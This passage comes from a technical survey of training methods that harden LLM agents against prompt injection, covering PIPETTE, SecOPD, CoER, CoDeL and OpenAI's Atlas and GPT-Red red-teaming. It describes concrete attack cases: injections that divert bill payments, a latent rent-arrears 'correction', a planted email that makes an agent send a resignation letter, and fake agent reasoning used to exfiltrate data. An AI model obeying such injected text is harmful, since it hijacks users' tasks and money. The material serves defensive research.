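An injection that succeeds with an ES of 0.25 earns 0.75, and one that succeeds with a fully familiar strategy earns 0. Any injection that fails also earns 0, unlike in RETA. Successful injections still earn a separate reward with twice the weight, so succeeding with a familiar strategy remains better than failing.

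The software rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps and keeps the older strategy records. Without these records, the attacker could return to a trick it had abandoned and be rewarded for it again.

The attacker broke 70.54% of the training cases on Qwen3-4B and collected 8,299 injections. On Llama it broke 41.07% and collected 2,112. With the same two kinds of defender training as before, these collections gave the lowest worst-case ASR in all four set-ups:

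- On Qwen3-4B, 20.0% after reinforcement learning and 2.5% after supervised training.
- On Llama, 10.0% after reinforcement learning and 5.0% after supervised training.

These were also the largest collections in the study, so fewer attacks are not always better. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* advises buyers to ask vendors how many distinct techniques their testing covered, which is sensible for a collection of any size.

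Some of the improvement may come from more sampling rather than from coverage. PIPETTE's attacker worked on 12 cases per training step, while RL-Hammer's and PISmith's worked on four. Over 250 steps, it visited each case more than five times on average, compared with fewer than two for the others. He and colleagues acknowledge that the collections differ in size and sampling. Running their attacker with the same sampling but without the coverage reward would have isolated the reward's effect.

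### Giving each token its own signal

A single reward for a whole trajectory discourages a correct payment along with the theft that follows it, and it discourages stopping early exactly as much as theft. Better attacks do not solve this problem. On-policy distillation instead gives feedback on each token. The student, the model being trained, writes a response, and a teacher scores each token by the probability the teacher would have given it. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information, which *Erase the Injected Region* (2026) calls privileged information.

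Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, applied this to prompt injection. The student responds to an input $p_a$ that contains an injection. The teacher, a frozen copy from before training, receives the clean input $p_c$, with the injection removed, and scores the student's tokens $z_1, z_2, \dots$ The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p_a)} \sum_t \big[\log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid p_a, z_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(z_t \mid p_c, z_{<t})\big],$$

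where $z_{<t}$ is the text written before token $t$. In the update, each token's advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.

Suppose that after paying the bill, the student begins a transfer to account 9023 with probability 0.5. The teacher, whose input contains no injection, gives the transfer a probability of 0.001. The advantage is $\log(0.001/0.5) \approx -6.2$, which strongly discourages the transfer. If both give the correct payment a probability of 0.9, its advantage is zero and training neither encourages nor discourages it. A teacher reading an ordinary bill would also give an unprompted "I cannot continue" a low probability, so the method discourages needless stopping at the point where it occurs.

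Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on about 19,000 generic instruction examples without tools. They tested it on SEP, a set of single-response tasks with injections in the data, and trained a new PISmith attacker against each defended model. An attack counted as successful if any of ten injections worked.

| Training | ASR, PISmith on SEP | ASR, static AgentDojo | UA, AgentDojo | BU, AgentDojo |
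| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97.9% | 26.7% | 74.0% | 92.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | 94.0% | 5.5% | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| GRPO | 61.2% | 0.7% | 79.2% | 82.5% |
| SecOPD | 9.0% | 4.7% | 79.8% | 90.7% |

SecOPD's advantage on SEP is very large. In one example, the injection asked for a sentence about winter to be added to an explanation of biodiversity. The Meta SecAlign and GRPO models explained biodiversity well and then added the sentence, while SecOPD gave only the explanation. Feedback on each token should help in cases like this, where a response can combine a good answer with text that follows the injection.

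The AgentDojo results are less favourable. SecOPD had a lower utility under attack (UA) than Meta SecAlign, and in the Slack suite its ASR was still 24.8%. GRPO had the lowest ASR but lost ten points of benign utility (BU). Its reward checked only whether the response followed the injection, not whether it did the user's task, so that loss is not a fair measure of trajectory rewards.

A student can get feedback on each token without on-policy training. *RAISED* (2026) records a frozen model's next-token probabilities on existing trajectories, adds injections to the tool outputs, and trains the student to reproduce the recorded probabilities. The student gets this feedback only on the prepared trajectories, not on ones it generates itself.

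### PIPETTE's two hints

Training on clean inputs makes SecOPD reason as if the injection weren't there. Peng and colleagues note that its reasoning doesn't mention attacks, which could hamper monitoring software that reads it. PIPETTE is meant to teach the agent to recognise the injection, so it leaves the injection in place and gives the teacher a hint.

The developer knows the exact injection during training. After the agent has produced an action, the software scores its tokens twice with the agent's current weights. In one pass, a safe hint $z^+$ quotes the injection and tells the model to ignore it. In the other, an unsafe hint $z^-$ quotes the same text and tells the model to follow it. The agent has neither hint when it acts. Both passes use the same attacked context and the same earlier tokens. If token $j$ has probability $p_j^+$ with the safe hint and $p_j^-$ with the unsafe one,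 its signal is

$$r_j = \log p_j^+ - \log p_j^-.$$

Using only the safe hint could reward side effects of its format, such as ending the reasoning early. The two hints share a format, so most of these side effects should cancel out.

PIPETTE adds this signal to the ordinary advantage for the whole trajectory:

$$A_j = A_{\text{traj}} + 0.1\,\text{clip}(r_j - b,\, -2,\, 2),$$

where $b$ is the average signal in the batch and the clip keeps the value between −2 and 2. On clean tasks, and before the injection arrives, the second term is zero. The loss is the usual clipped one,

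$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_j \min\big(\rho_j A_j,\; \text{clip}(\rho_j, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_j\big),$$

where $\rho_j$ is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and $\epsilon$ limits how far that ratio can influence the update.

Here is the effect on three actions from failed attempts at the bill task. The probabilities are invented. Each attempt has a trajectory advantage of −0.58, as in the earlier GRPO example, and $b$ is zero.

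| Action | Probability with safe hint | Probability with unsafe hint | Signal $r_j$ | Final advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pays account 4417 | 0.90 | 0.30 | +1.10 | −0.47 |
| Pays account 9023 | 0.01 | 0.80 | −4.38 | −0.78 |
| Stops early | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.58 |

The signal can change an advantage by at most 0.2, so training still discourages the correct payment here, though less than it discourages the theft. The signal matters more when every attempt in a group earns the same rewards, because the trajectory advantage is then zero and the model would learn nothing from ordinary GRPO. With the signal, the correct payment gets +0.11 and the theft gets −0.20.

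In this example, PIPETTE encourages the steps that continue the user's task but doesn't directly penalize stopping early, because neither hint makes stopping likely. SecOPD's clean teacher would probably discourage an unnecessary stop more directly.

The defender's training also includes two changes that address RETA's tendency to reject useful data. First, a quarter of the tasks are clean. Second, the reasoning check requires each tool call to serve a goal the user authorised, though retrieved data may supply the details.

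### Results on four models

He and colleagues tested the complete method on four models. They ran the adaptive attacks on three of them, using the same 40 AgentDojo cases.

| Model and defence | ASR, tree search | UA, tree search | ASR, genetic search | UA, genetic search | BU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 7.5% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta SecAlign | 2.5% | 15.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 29.9% |
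| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0.0% | 25.0% | 2.5% | 30.0% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 40.0% | 97.5% | 70.0% | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15.0% | 95.0% | 30.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5% | 87.5% | 5.0% | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, none added | 50.0% | 87.5% | 92.5% | 85.0% | 50.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 5.0% | 85.0% | 10.0% | 82.5% | 49.5% |

(GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, already has training that teaches it to give trusted instructions priority.)

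PIPETTE's adaptive ASR ranged from 0% to 10%. The fall from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B is the most impressive result, because the tree search had found a working injection for almost every case before training. The test was much easier on Llama, where the search had initially broken only three cases.

PIPETTE's agent also did better than SecOPD's at completing the user's task without being hijacked. Under genetic search, PIPETTE's agent did so in at least 34 of the 40 cases. SecOPD's did so in at most 28, since the attack succeeded in the other 12. However, SecOPD trained on generic text, while PIPETTE trained on agent tasks that share email, calendar, banking and file tools with AgentDojo.

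The Meta SecAlign comparison is also problematic because Meta SecAlign's Llama model completed 29 of 97 clean tasks in PIPETTE's tests but 45 in the same group's RETA paper. Such a large difference suggests that this baseline's results depend heavily on details of the set-up.

On Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE had a BU of 64.95% (63 clean tasks), compared with 61.86% (60 tasks) undefended. The other three models each changed by one task. The agents kept their ordinary abilities, but there is no good evidence that they improved. Static attacks on AgentDojo had an average ASR of 0.48% on Qwen3-4B, down from 33.3%, and at most 2.24% on the other models. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), whose tasks are less similar to the training tasks, the average ASR ranged from 0.50% to 1.75% across the four models.

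PIPETTE adds much less delay than RETA. Across AgentDojo's suites, Qwen3-4B's average run with PIPETTE took between 0.47 seconds less and 0.62 seconds more than without a defence.

### What each part contributed

He et al. tested the defender's components on Qwen3-4B, always training on PIPETTE's collection of attacks. They measured ASR and UA on 420 ChatInject cases.

| Training | ASR | UA | BU |
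| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Outcome reward only | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| Outcome and reasoning | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
| Outcome, reasoning and token signal | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

The outcome reward produced nearly all the gain in security, reducing hijacks from 194 to 15. Adding the reasoning warm-up and reward raised completed user tasks from 191 to 239. Adding the token signal then prevented four more hijacks and raised completed tasks by five under attack and by four on clean data.

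With the outcome reward alone, the agent neither obeyed the injection nor finished the user's task in at least 214 of the 420 runs. That minimum was 171 with reasoning added and 170 with the token signal. Some of these runs failed for ordinary reasons, since a 4-billion-parameter model often can't complete the task anyway. Still, at least in this test, the reasoning seems to account for most of the drop, even though the token signal was introduced to stop the agent from giving up.

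The ablation used only a static attack, and Qwen3-4B is the only model on which the full method was not tested against the adaptive searches. So we don't know how much the token signal helps against an attacker who adapts, or how the full method compares with the 20% worst-case ASR that plain reinforcement learning reached on the same collection.

The adaptive tests also have limits. The search used a 4-billion-parameter attacking model, and He and colleagues expect that a larger budget could find more successful attacks. They chose the 40 cases because static attacks had succeeded in them against the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the results don't estimate the ASR on AgentDojo as a whole. The 10% result on GPT-OSS-20B comes from 4 hijacks in 40 cases, which gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 23%.

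PIPETTE's attacker, like RETA's, trains only against the original agent. The PIPETTE paper leaves further rounds to future work and notes that a new attacker, starting from the original model, might find too few successes to learn from because the hardened agent resists so many attacks.

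## Alternating rounds of attack and defence (CoER and CoDeL)

Unlike PIPETTE, two systems from September 2026 run further rounds of attack and defence, with new attacks as the agent improves. CoER trains an attacking model and an agent against each other, then trains the agent to imitate stronger models. CoDeL keeps the attacking model's weights fixed and searches for new injections before every update of the agent.

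### Several injections in one run

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) builds both the attacker and the agent from Qwen3.5-9B. The attacker can inject text at several prepared places in the tool outputs during one run. Each time the agent reaches one of these places, the attacker receives the user task, its own earlier attempts, the agent's visible actions and the exact tool call it must get the agent to make. It does not receive the agent's private reasoning.

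In one shopping task, the agent responded to the first injection by deciding to search more broadly. In the next injection, the attacker claimed that the search results were incomplete and that the agent could open the full catalogue only by following a verification procedure, whose steps were the attack.

Extra attempts help the attacker. Against the original agent, the trained attacker succeeded in 28.6% of cases with one injection, 38.8% with up to three, and 42.1% with no limit. When Zhang and colleagues hid the agent's reactions and the earlier attempts from the attacker, its success rate with up to three injections fell to 29.6%.

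Longer tasks were also riskier. The attacker hijacked the original agent in 24.9% of tasks that took at most three tool calls and 55.6% of those that took eight or more. That fits the earlier argument that risk builds up over a trajectory, although long and short tasks may differ in other ways.

### Rewards and opponents in CoER

The attacker first learned by imitation. Two larger models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Seed2.0, attacked the original agent, and Zhang and colleagues kept 3,995 successful runs. The attacker learned from every injection in these runs, including those that failed before a later one worked.

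Both models then train by reinforcement learning with PPO, the older alternative to GRPO. There are no strict turns, because each model updates as its finished runs come in. Programs check how each run ended and assign these rewards:

| How the run ends | Attacker's reward | Agent's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injected task done | 1 | −1 |
| User task done, injected task not done | 0.05 | 1 |
| Neither done | 0.05 | −0.2 |

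(The attacker earns the 0.05 only if all its injections had a valid format.)

Here the agent loses less reward by stopping early than by allowing a theft, whereas ARLAS treats the two alike. Suppose an agent has a probability $p$ of being hijacked if it continues, and will otherwise finish the task. Continuing gives an average reward of $1 - 2p$ and stopping gives −0.2, so continuing is better whenever $p$ is below 60%. The agent therefore has little reason to stop at the first suspicious sentence.

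A quarter of the training tasks contain no attack. Of the attacked runs, 40% pair the newest attacker with the newest agent, 25% pair an older attacker with the newest agent, and 25% pair the newest attacker with an older agent. The other 10% use fixed templates. ARLAS keeps old attackers to prevent cycling, but it always trains the attacker against the newest agent.

Zhang and colleagues compared four choices of past opponents, with one training run for each. The attack success rate (ASR) was 28.5% with no past opponents, 28.0% with old attackers only, 27.6% with old agents only and 26.4% with both. The highest and lowest rates differ by only 25 of 1,187 cases, so the benefit for the agent may be due to chance. Training against old agents made the attacker somewhat stronger. Its ASR rose from 57.4% to 63.1% against the original agent and from 27.4% to 29.2% against the co-trained one.

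The main test has 1,187 attacked cases and 157 clean tasks from the seven suites of AgentDojo and AgentDyn combined. The training tasks are rewritten tasks from the same suites, but exclude the official test configurations. Safe completion is the share of attacked runs in which the agent finishes the user task without carrying out the injected one.

| Agent | ASR | UA | Safe completion | BU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
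| Original Qwen3.5-9B | 41.3% | 61.1% | 39.6% | 77.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed templates | 31.0% | 63.2% | 46.7% | 75.6% |
| Co-training, no past opponents | 28.1% | 68.5% | 52.9% | 80.0% |
| Co-training with past opponents | 25.8% | 69.1% | 54.8% | 79.2% |
| Full CoER, with refinement | 0.2% | 76.5% | 76.2% | 80.5% |

After co-training alone, about a quarter of attacks still succeeded. As in ARLAS, the attacker gained on the agent during training. Among runs that reached an injection, the attacker's success rate rose from 29% in the first quarter of training to 40% in the last. Nearly all the remaining improvement in the table comes from the step after co-training.

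### Refinement by imitation

For supervised refinement, Zhang and colleagues reused attackers from the co-training run against two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which acted as teachers by performing the training tasks. They kept a teacher's run only if it completed the user task, resisted the attack and ended normally. They then removed runs with tool errors, more than two repeated calls or more than 15 turns.

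Of 7,859 safe and successful runs, 6,974 passed the screen. Keeping one run per task configuration, adding some runs without an injection, and removing duplicates left 5,760 runs. The co-trained agent was then trained to reproduce everything the teachers wrote in these runs, using the standard next-token prediction loss, with no further reinforcement learning.

This is fixed fine-tuning, as described earlier. The teachers started each task from the beginning, so the agent never practised recovering from its own mistakes. The attacks adapted within each run, but to the teacher's behaviour rather than the agent's.

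To separate the contributions, Zhang and colleagues repeated the refinement from two starting models and with two sets of demonstrations. They kept the teachers, the number of demonstrations and the amount of training the same. The table gives the number of hijacks in 1,187 cases.

| Starting model | Teachers faced fixed attacks | Teachers faced co-trained attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original agent | 178 (15.0%) | 71 (6.0%) |
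| Co-trained agent | 107 (9.0%) | 3 (0.3%) |

The original agent, trained only by supervised imitation under fixed attacks, was hijacked 178 times. In a comparable single run, the agent co-trained without refinement was hijacked 313 times. The original agent also completed more tasks safely (700, against 642). We therefore can't assume that reinforcement learning on whole trajectories beats supervised training on prepared ones.

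Reinforcement learning still contributed to the best result in two ways. It produced the attackers that made the demonstrations more useful, and it gave the agent a better starting point for learning from those demonstrations. Supervised and reinforcement training therefore can't be sharply contrasted here, because reinforcement learning supplied data for the supervised training.

The teachers' strength may explain much of the gain from supervised training. GLM-5.2, which supplied 4,662 of the 5,760 demonstrations, was hijacked in only 5 of 1,186 test cases. A developer whose agent is already the strongest model available could not get demonstrations from a stronger one.

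### CoER against an unfamiliar attacker

The main test uses a frozen attacker from CoER's own co-training run. The demonstrations also came from runs against attackers from the same population, so the ASR of 0.2% shows that the agent learned to resist a familiar attacker. But when four saved attackers each made two attempts per case, the share of cases with at least one hijack rose to 5.0%.

Zhang and colleagues also used AgentLAB, a benchmark in which GPT-5.4 writes the attacks and may revise each one once. It shares tools with the training tasks, but the types of injected task are new. These are the results over 949 cases:

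| Agent | Hijacks | ASR | Safe completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 355 | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| Co-trained | 150 | 15.8% | 70.4% |
| Full CoER | 134 | 14.1% | 77.1% |

Here co-training prevented 205 hijacks, and refinement prevented only 16 more, which could be due to chance. Against CoER's own attacker, refinement had helped more than co-training. Either the agent learned that attacker's habits from the demonstrations, or the demonstrations covered that attacker's goals but not the new ones. Refinement still helped the agent finish its work, with 64 more safe completions than after co-training.

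In another test, Zhang and colleagues froze the finished agent and continued training an attacker against it. The attacker never succeeded in more than 0.6% of the runs it reached. But it started at 0.36%, about one success in 280 runs, so it had very few successes to learn from. This is the difficulty that He and colleagues foresaw for a second round of PIPETTE.

CoER's overall benign utility (BU) in the official test was unchanged at 127 of 157 clean tasks. The agent completed fewer AgentDojo tasks (84 of 97, down from 91) but more AgentDyn tasks (43 of 60, up from 36). In the banking suite, it completed 11 of 16 tasks, down from 15.

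The reinforcement-learning stage used 56 GPUs, 40 of them only to generate runs. Zhang and colleagues selected the agent saved at step 430. They do not report the total training time or the cost of the teachers' runs.

### Tree search as the attacker

CoDeL's attacker needs no training. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses GLM-5.2 to write injections and improves them with Monte Carlo tree search, which makes more of its attempts on branches that have done well. *AgentVigil* (2025) had already used such a search to test agents, and CoDeL uses it inside the training loop.

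The system looks for latent attacks, in which the agent keeps working normally for a few steps before doing harm. To show why these attacks matter, Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 AgentDojo injections by hand so that the harmful step fitted into the user's workflow, leaving the attacker's goal, the tool and the position unchanged. The ASR rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta SecAlign and from 8.3% to 54.2% against TSGuard, a model that checks proposed tool calls.

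One attack the search found appears in a landlord's notice raising the rent from €1,200 to €1,350. An added "correction" instructs the agent to update the standing order first, as the user wants, and then to send €50 of arrears to the attacker's account because the increase began a month earlier. Yang and colleagues call this reasoning financially sound, but one month at the old rent would leave €150 unpaid, a discrepancy the agent could have noticed by checking the sum.

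Latency measures how long the agent behaves normally after an injection. It is the number of steps from the injection to the first action that advances the attacker's goal, divided by the length of the longer run, clean or attacked. If the agent reads a planted instruction to send money at step 1, sends the money at step 4, and the longer run has six steps, the latency is $3/6 = 0.5$.

### One search round

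Each user task has its own tree. The branches first divide by the step at which the injection appears, then by attack method, then by the exact text. Twenty handwritten methods, such as posing as an authority or inventing an error that needs fixing, provide the first branches. One round then goes as follows:

1. The software descends the tree, choosing at each level the branch $v$ with the highest score. With $N_v$ attempts on the branch, $S_v$ successes, mean latency $\tilde\Lambda_v$ over those successes and $N_u$ attempts on its parent, the score is

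$$\frac{S_v}{N_v}\,\tilde\Lambda_v + 1.414\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_u}{N_v}}.$$

2. GLM-5.2 extends the chosen branch. It can write a new strategy for the task (seeding), combine two that have worked (crossover), or make one stealthier without changing its goal (mutation).
3. After 15 attacks on the task, the current agent runs it with each injection in place, and also runs it clean. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, compares the runs and decides whether the attack worked and where the agent first went off course.
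4. The software updates the counts on every branch that led to each attack.

Suppose the tree for the bill-paying task has three methods with ten attempts each (the numbers are invented):

| Method | Successes | Mean latency | Success rate × latency | Full score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poses as the bank | 6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| Adds a correction to the bill | 4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.02 |
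| Demands urgent payment | 0 | none | 0 | 0.82 |

The search continues with the correction, although posing as the bank works more often. The second term of the score, which favours branches with few attempts, is the same for all three here. A method that always worked but had a latency of 0.1 would still score lower than the correction.

The counts carry over to the next round, when the agent has changed. A branch that the agent has just learned to resist keeps its old successes, so the search may return to it several times before new failures lower its score.

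*PIPETTE* argues that search requires too much computation to produce thousands of training injections, because it can take hundreds of agent runs per task. CoDeL's 15 attacks per task over up to 12 rounds can also require nearly 200 runs. CoDeL's whole procedure nevertheless took about 14 hours on eight A100 processors and about 2,000 calls to GLM-5.2, at a cost of about $20. The agents had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and training them required sampling single steps instead of whole runs.

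### Scoring the next step

In the first round, CoDeL trains its agent by supervised learning. Where an attack succeeded, the software replaces the agent's mistake with a refusal of the injection, followed by the steps of the clean run. Later rounds use GDPO, the method from RETA that normalises each reward separately.

For this training, the software replays a saved history up to the point where the injection has entered the context, and the agent proposes eight alternatives for the next step. A quarter of the replayed histories contain no injection, to keep the agent in practice at using harmless tool outputs.

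Two judges, both running on Qwen3.6-27B, score each proposed step during the run. The safety judge gives 2 to a step that resists the injection, −8 to one that obeys it and −0.5 if the case is unclear. The progress judge gives 1.2 for advancing the user's task, −0.15 for a harmless detour and −2.5 for wasting the step. Badly formatted actions incur a further penalty of up to 0.5.

Yang and colleagues chose −8 so that the agent should decline once it thinks an attack more than 27% likely. That calculation adds up the raw rewards, but GDPO normalises them first. If the safety scores in a group are all 2 or −8, replacing −8 with −1 gives exactly the same update. Suppose six of eight steps pay the bill, one refuses to continue and one sends the attacker $1,000:

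| Next step | Safety | Progress | Sum before rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pays the bill (six times) | +0.38 | +0.58 | +0.96 |
| Refuses to continue | +0.38 | −1.73 | −1.35 |
| Sends $1,000 | −2.65 | −1.73 | −4.38 |

As in RETA, the penalty for theft depends on how rare theft is in the group, and the value −8 matters only when some verdicts are unclear.

Judging single steps makes it clear which action earned the reward and distinguishes a refusal from a theft before the run ends. It also takes much less compute, since each sample is one step long.

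The loss is greatest for the latent attacks that CoDeL is designed to find. In the rent example, the correct next step after reading the notice is to update the standing order, and a hijacked agent does the same. The theft comes a step later, so all eight samples may earn full marks, which makes their advantages zero and gives no learning signal. CoDeL multiplies the advantages from latent attacks by up to 2.5 (1.75 at a latency of 0.5), but this has no effect when the advantages are zero. The supervised round may partly compensate, because its corrected runs teach the agent to name the injection as soon as it appears.

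### CoDeL's results

Yang and colleagues compared CoDeL with nine defences on AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ASB, retraining the fine-tuned defences on their own data splits. These are some of the AgentDojo results for Qwen2.5-7B. A run counts towards utility under attack (UA) only if the agent also resists the injection.

| Defence | ASR | UA | BU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.4% | 43.2% | 63.2% |
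| RETA | 11.9% | 51.7% | 61.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | 6.8% | 60.2% | 45.6% |
| SecOPD | 4.6% | 34.3% | 27.3% |
| CoDeL | 4.2% | 83.1% | 77.9% |

CoDeL's main advantage is that the agent completes more tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B, Meta SecAlign had a lower ASR than CoDeL (2.5% against 5.1%), but CoDeL had a higher UA (79.7% against 61.0%) and a higher BU (81.9% against 45.6%). CoDeL's ASR was 1.0% to 2.0% on InjecAgent and 0% to 4.3% on ASB.

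These figures are not comparable with other AgentDojo results, because Qwen3.5-9B simulates the tools and judges the outcomes that AgentDojo checks with code. In a comparison with human labels, the attack judge wrongly counted 2 of 40 failed attacks as successes, an error rate about as large as CoDeL's ASR. The baselines may also be weaker than they should be. SecOPD lowered BU by 36 points here, but by only 2 points in Peng and colleagues' tests on a larger model.

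The attacks in the table come from the benchmarks rather than CoDeL's search, but they are static. Yang and colleagues also used AutoDojo and ASPI, benchmarks that adapt their injections to the defended agent. CoDeL's ASR was 8.1% on AutoDojo and 12.4% on ASPI, versus 18.9% and 17.5% for Meta SecAlign. Both tests build on AgentDojo, where the agent had trained, but their attackers are different. A third test, LatentDojo, gives less independent evidence because its 132 attacks came from CoDeL's own search against a frozen agent.

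### Does renewing the attacker help?

Yang and colleagues froze each side in turn. With the agent frozen, the attack search raised its success rate from 27.3% to 66.2%, but only to 51.0% when it ignored latency. With the attacks fixed to AgentDojo's static suite, the ASR during training fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds, after which the agent had little left to learn from.

On the final test, the agent trained on static attacks had an ASR of 9.7%, a UA of 76.2% and a BU of 70.4%. Full CoDeL did better on all three, with 4.2%, 83.1% and 77.9%, even though the static attacks resembled those in the test, which should have helped the first agent. But the two agents' training attacks differed in kind and variety, as well as in whether they were renewed during training. A large batch of latent attacks, found once against the original agent as in RETA's frozen-target design, might have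 worked just as well as full CoDeL.

CoER's nearest comparison has the same problem. Training against a co-trained attacker instead of fixed templates, without past opponents, lowered ASR from 31.0% to 28.1% and raised safe completion from 46.7% to 52.9%. The test attacker also came from co-training, which probably favoured the co-trained agent.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) provides support from a larger system. It trained a smaller GPT-5-series model against three kinds of attacker. Two were frozen language models, one of which could query the defender and revise its attacks. The third trained alongside the defender, and produced the fastest gains and the best final robustness. The attacks were direct injections, written in the user's own message. The frozen attackers had no attack training, so the result shows the value of training an attacker as much as the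 value of continuing to update it as the defender learns.

The pressure on the agent also depends on how the attacker finds new attacks. The success rate of CoDeL's search fell from 29.4% in the first round to 3.2% in the tenth, whereas CoER's attacker became more successful as it trained. A search with fixed weights may run out of useful attacks sooner than a trained attacker, but the two systems differ in too many ways to be sure.

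A fairer test would start two runs from the same trained attacker, then freeze it in one and keep training it in the other. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), another co-training system for agents, uses a similar baseline that freezes the attacker after supervised training and trains only the defender. In the related field of code security, *Peer Pressure* (2026) found that freezing either side removed most of the gain from co-training.

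## What developers of deployed agents do

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use reinforcement learning to train their commercial agents to resist prompt injection. They publish less about it than academic researchers do, and their products also contain filters, warnings and approval steps. Outsiders can therefore find out what the companies do more easily than they can tell how much the training contributes.

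### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser views web pages and clicks and types in the user's browser, often while the user is logged in to email or other accounts. In December 2025, OpenAI gave all Atlas users a newly trained version of this agent and stronger safeguards because an internal attacker had discovered a new class of prompt injections. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how that attacker works.

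The attacker is a language model that learns by reinforcement learning from its own successes and failures. Before it commits to an injection, it can test drafts:

1. The attacker proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the target agent as if it had come across that text during a task.
3. The attacker receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. It revises the injection and tests it again, repeating this several times before submitting a final version.

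This record gives the attacker more information than a pass or fail would. Suppose an injection in bill.txt fails to produce the $1,000 transfer. The agent may never have read that far into the file, or it may have read the request and decided that the user had asked for only one payment. Both failures earn the same reward, but the attacker should move the text in the first case and find a better pretext in the second.

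OpenAI doesn't show the agent's full reasoning to users, so an outside attacker has to guess it from the agent's behaviour. OpenAI hopes that its access to this reasoning, its knowledge of its own defences and its computing power will let it find attacks before outsiders do. OpenAI does not measure how much access to the reasoning helps. In CoER, hiding the agent's visible reactions and the earlier attempts from the attacker made it less successful.

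OpenAI gives three reasons for choosing reinforcement learning. First, harmful tasks such as sending an email or making a bank transfer take many steps, and whether the attack succeeded is known only at the end. Reinforcement learning can learn from such delayed rewards. Second, OpenAI can train its strongest models as attackers, so the attacker improves as the models do. Third, the method can use a lot of computation, and it resembles the way human attackers learn by trial and error.

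According to OpenAI, most earlier automated attackers could only make an agent print a set phrase or call one wrong tool. Its own attacker steered agents through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps and used strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports.

In OpenAI's published example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox that tells the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent finds the email while working on this request, sends the resignation and never writes the reply.

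OpenAI continuously trains new versions of the agent against its best attackers and prioritizes attacks that currently work. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context. If outsiders start using a new technique, OpenAI can imitate it in the same loop.

The company doesn't report the attack success rate (ASR) against the agent before or after the update, or how often either version finishes its tasks. It also doesn't describe the agent's reward. It says that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and advises users to keep the agent logged out where possible, check what it asks them to confirm and avoid broad instructions such as "take whatever action is needed".

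### GPT-Red and later OpenAI models

OpenAI gave a much fuller account of its methods in July 2026, when it introduced GPT-Red. Like the Atlas attacker, GPT-Red tests draft attacks on a target model before submitting one. Some of its training scenarios involve browser agents that work from screenshots, as Atlas does. In those scenarios, GPT-Red may alter only a set region, such as a banner advertisement or a comment. OpenAI mentions earlier versions of GPT-Red in its announcement but doesn't say whether the Atlas attacker was one of them.

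GPT-Red is allowed to change one tool response or a few ordinary files in each run, but not privileged files such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. An attack that breaks these rules receives no reward. Without this penalty, the attacker could get rewards for altering things that no real attacker could reach.

In preliminary runs with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, the mode collapse that PIPETTE's reward for new strategies is meant to prevent. Wallace and colleagues instead trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses. When they trained an early version against nine frozen models, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each model's weakness.

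Late in training, GPT-Red learned to write text that resembles the target agent's own reasoning. In one case, it altered a search result to include what looked like the agent's reasoning about a company policy, followed by a command to send data to an outside address. The agent treated this reasoning as its own and ran the command.

GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After developing its attacks in a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. Attacks developed in simulation can therefore work on a deployed system, and the Atlas loop also depends on this transfer.

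In a copy of a public competition, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Some of this lead comes from GPT-Red testing drafts on the target. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without access to the target, and did much better with access.

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red and then used it to generate injections for the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, the production model, which had not taken part in the co-training. That order resembles RETA's, although GPT-Red had trained against defenders that were also improving.

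OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept one set of tasks from each area, and all agentic coding tasks, out of training for use in testing. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. OpenAI says the training did not reduce the model's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests, but gives no figures for either.

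### Google's earlier defence of Gemini

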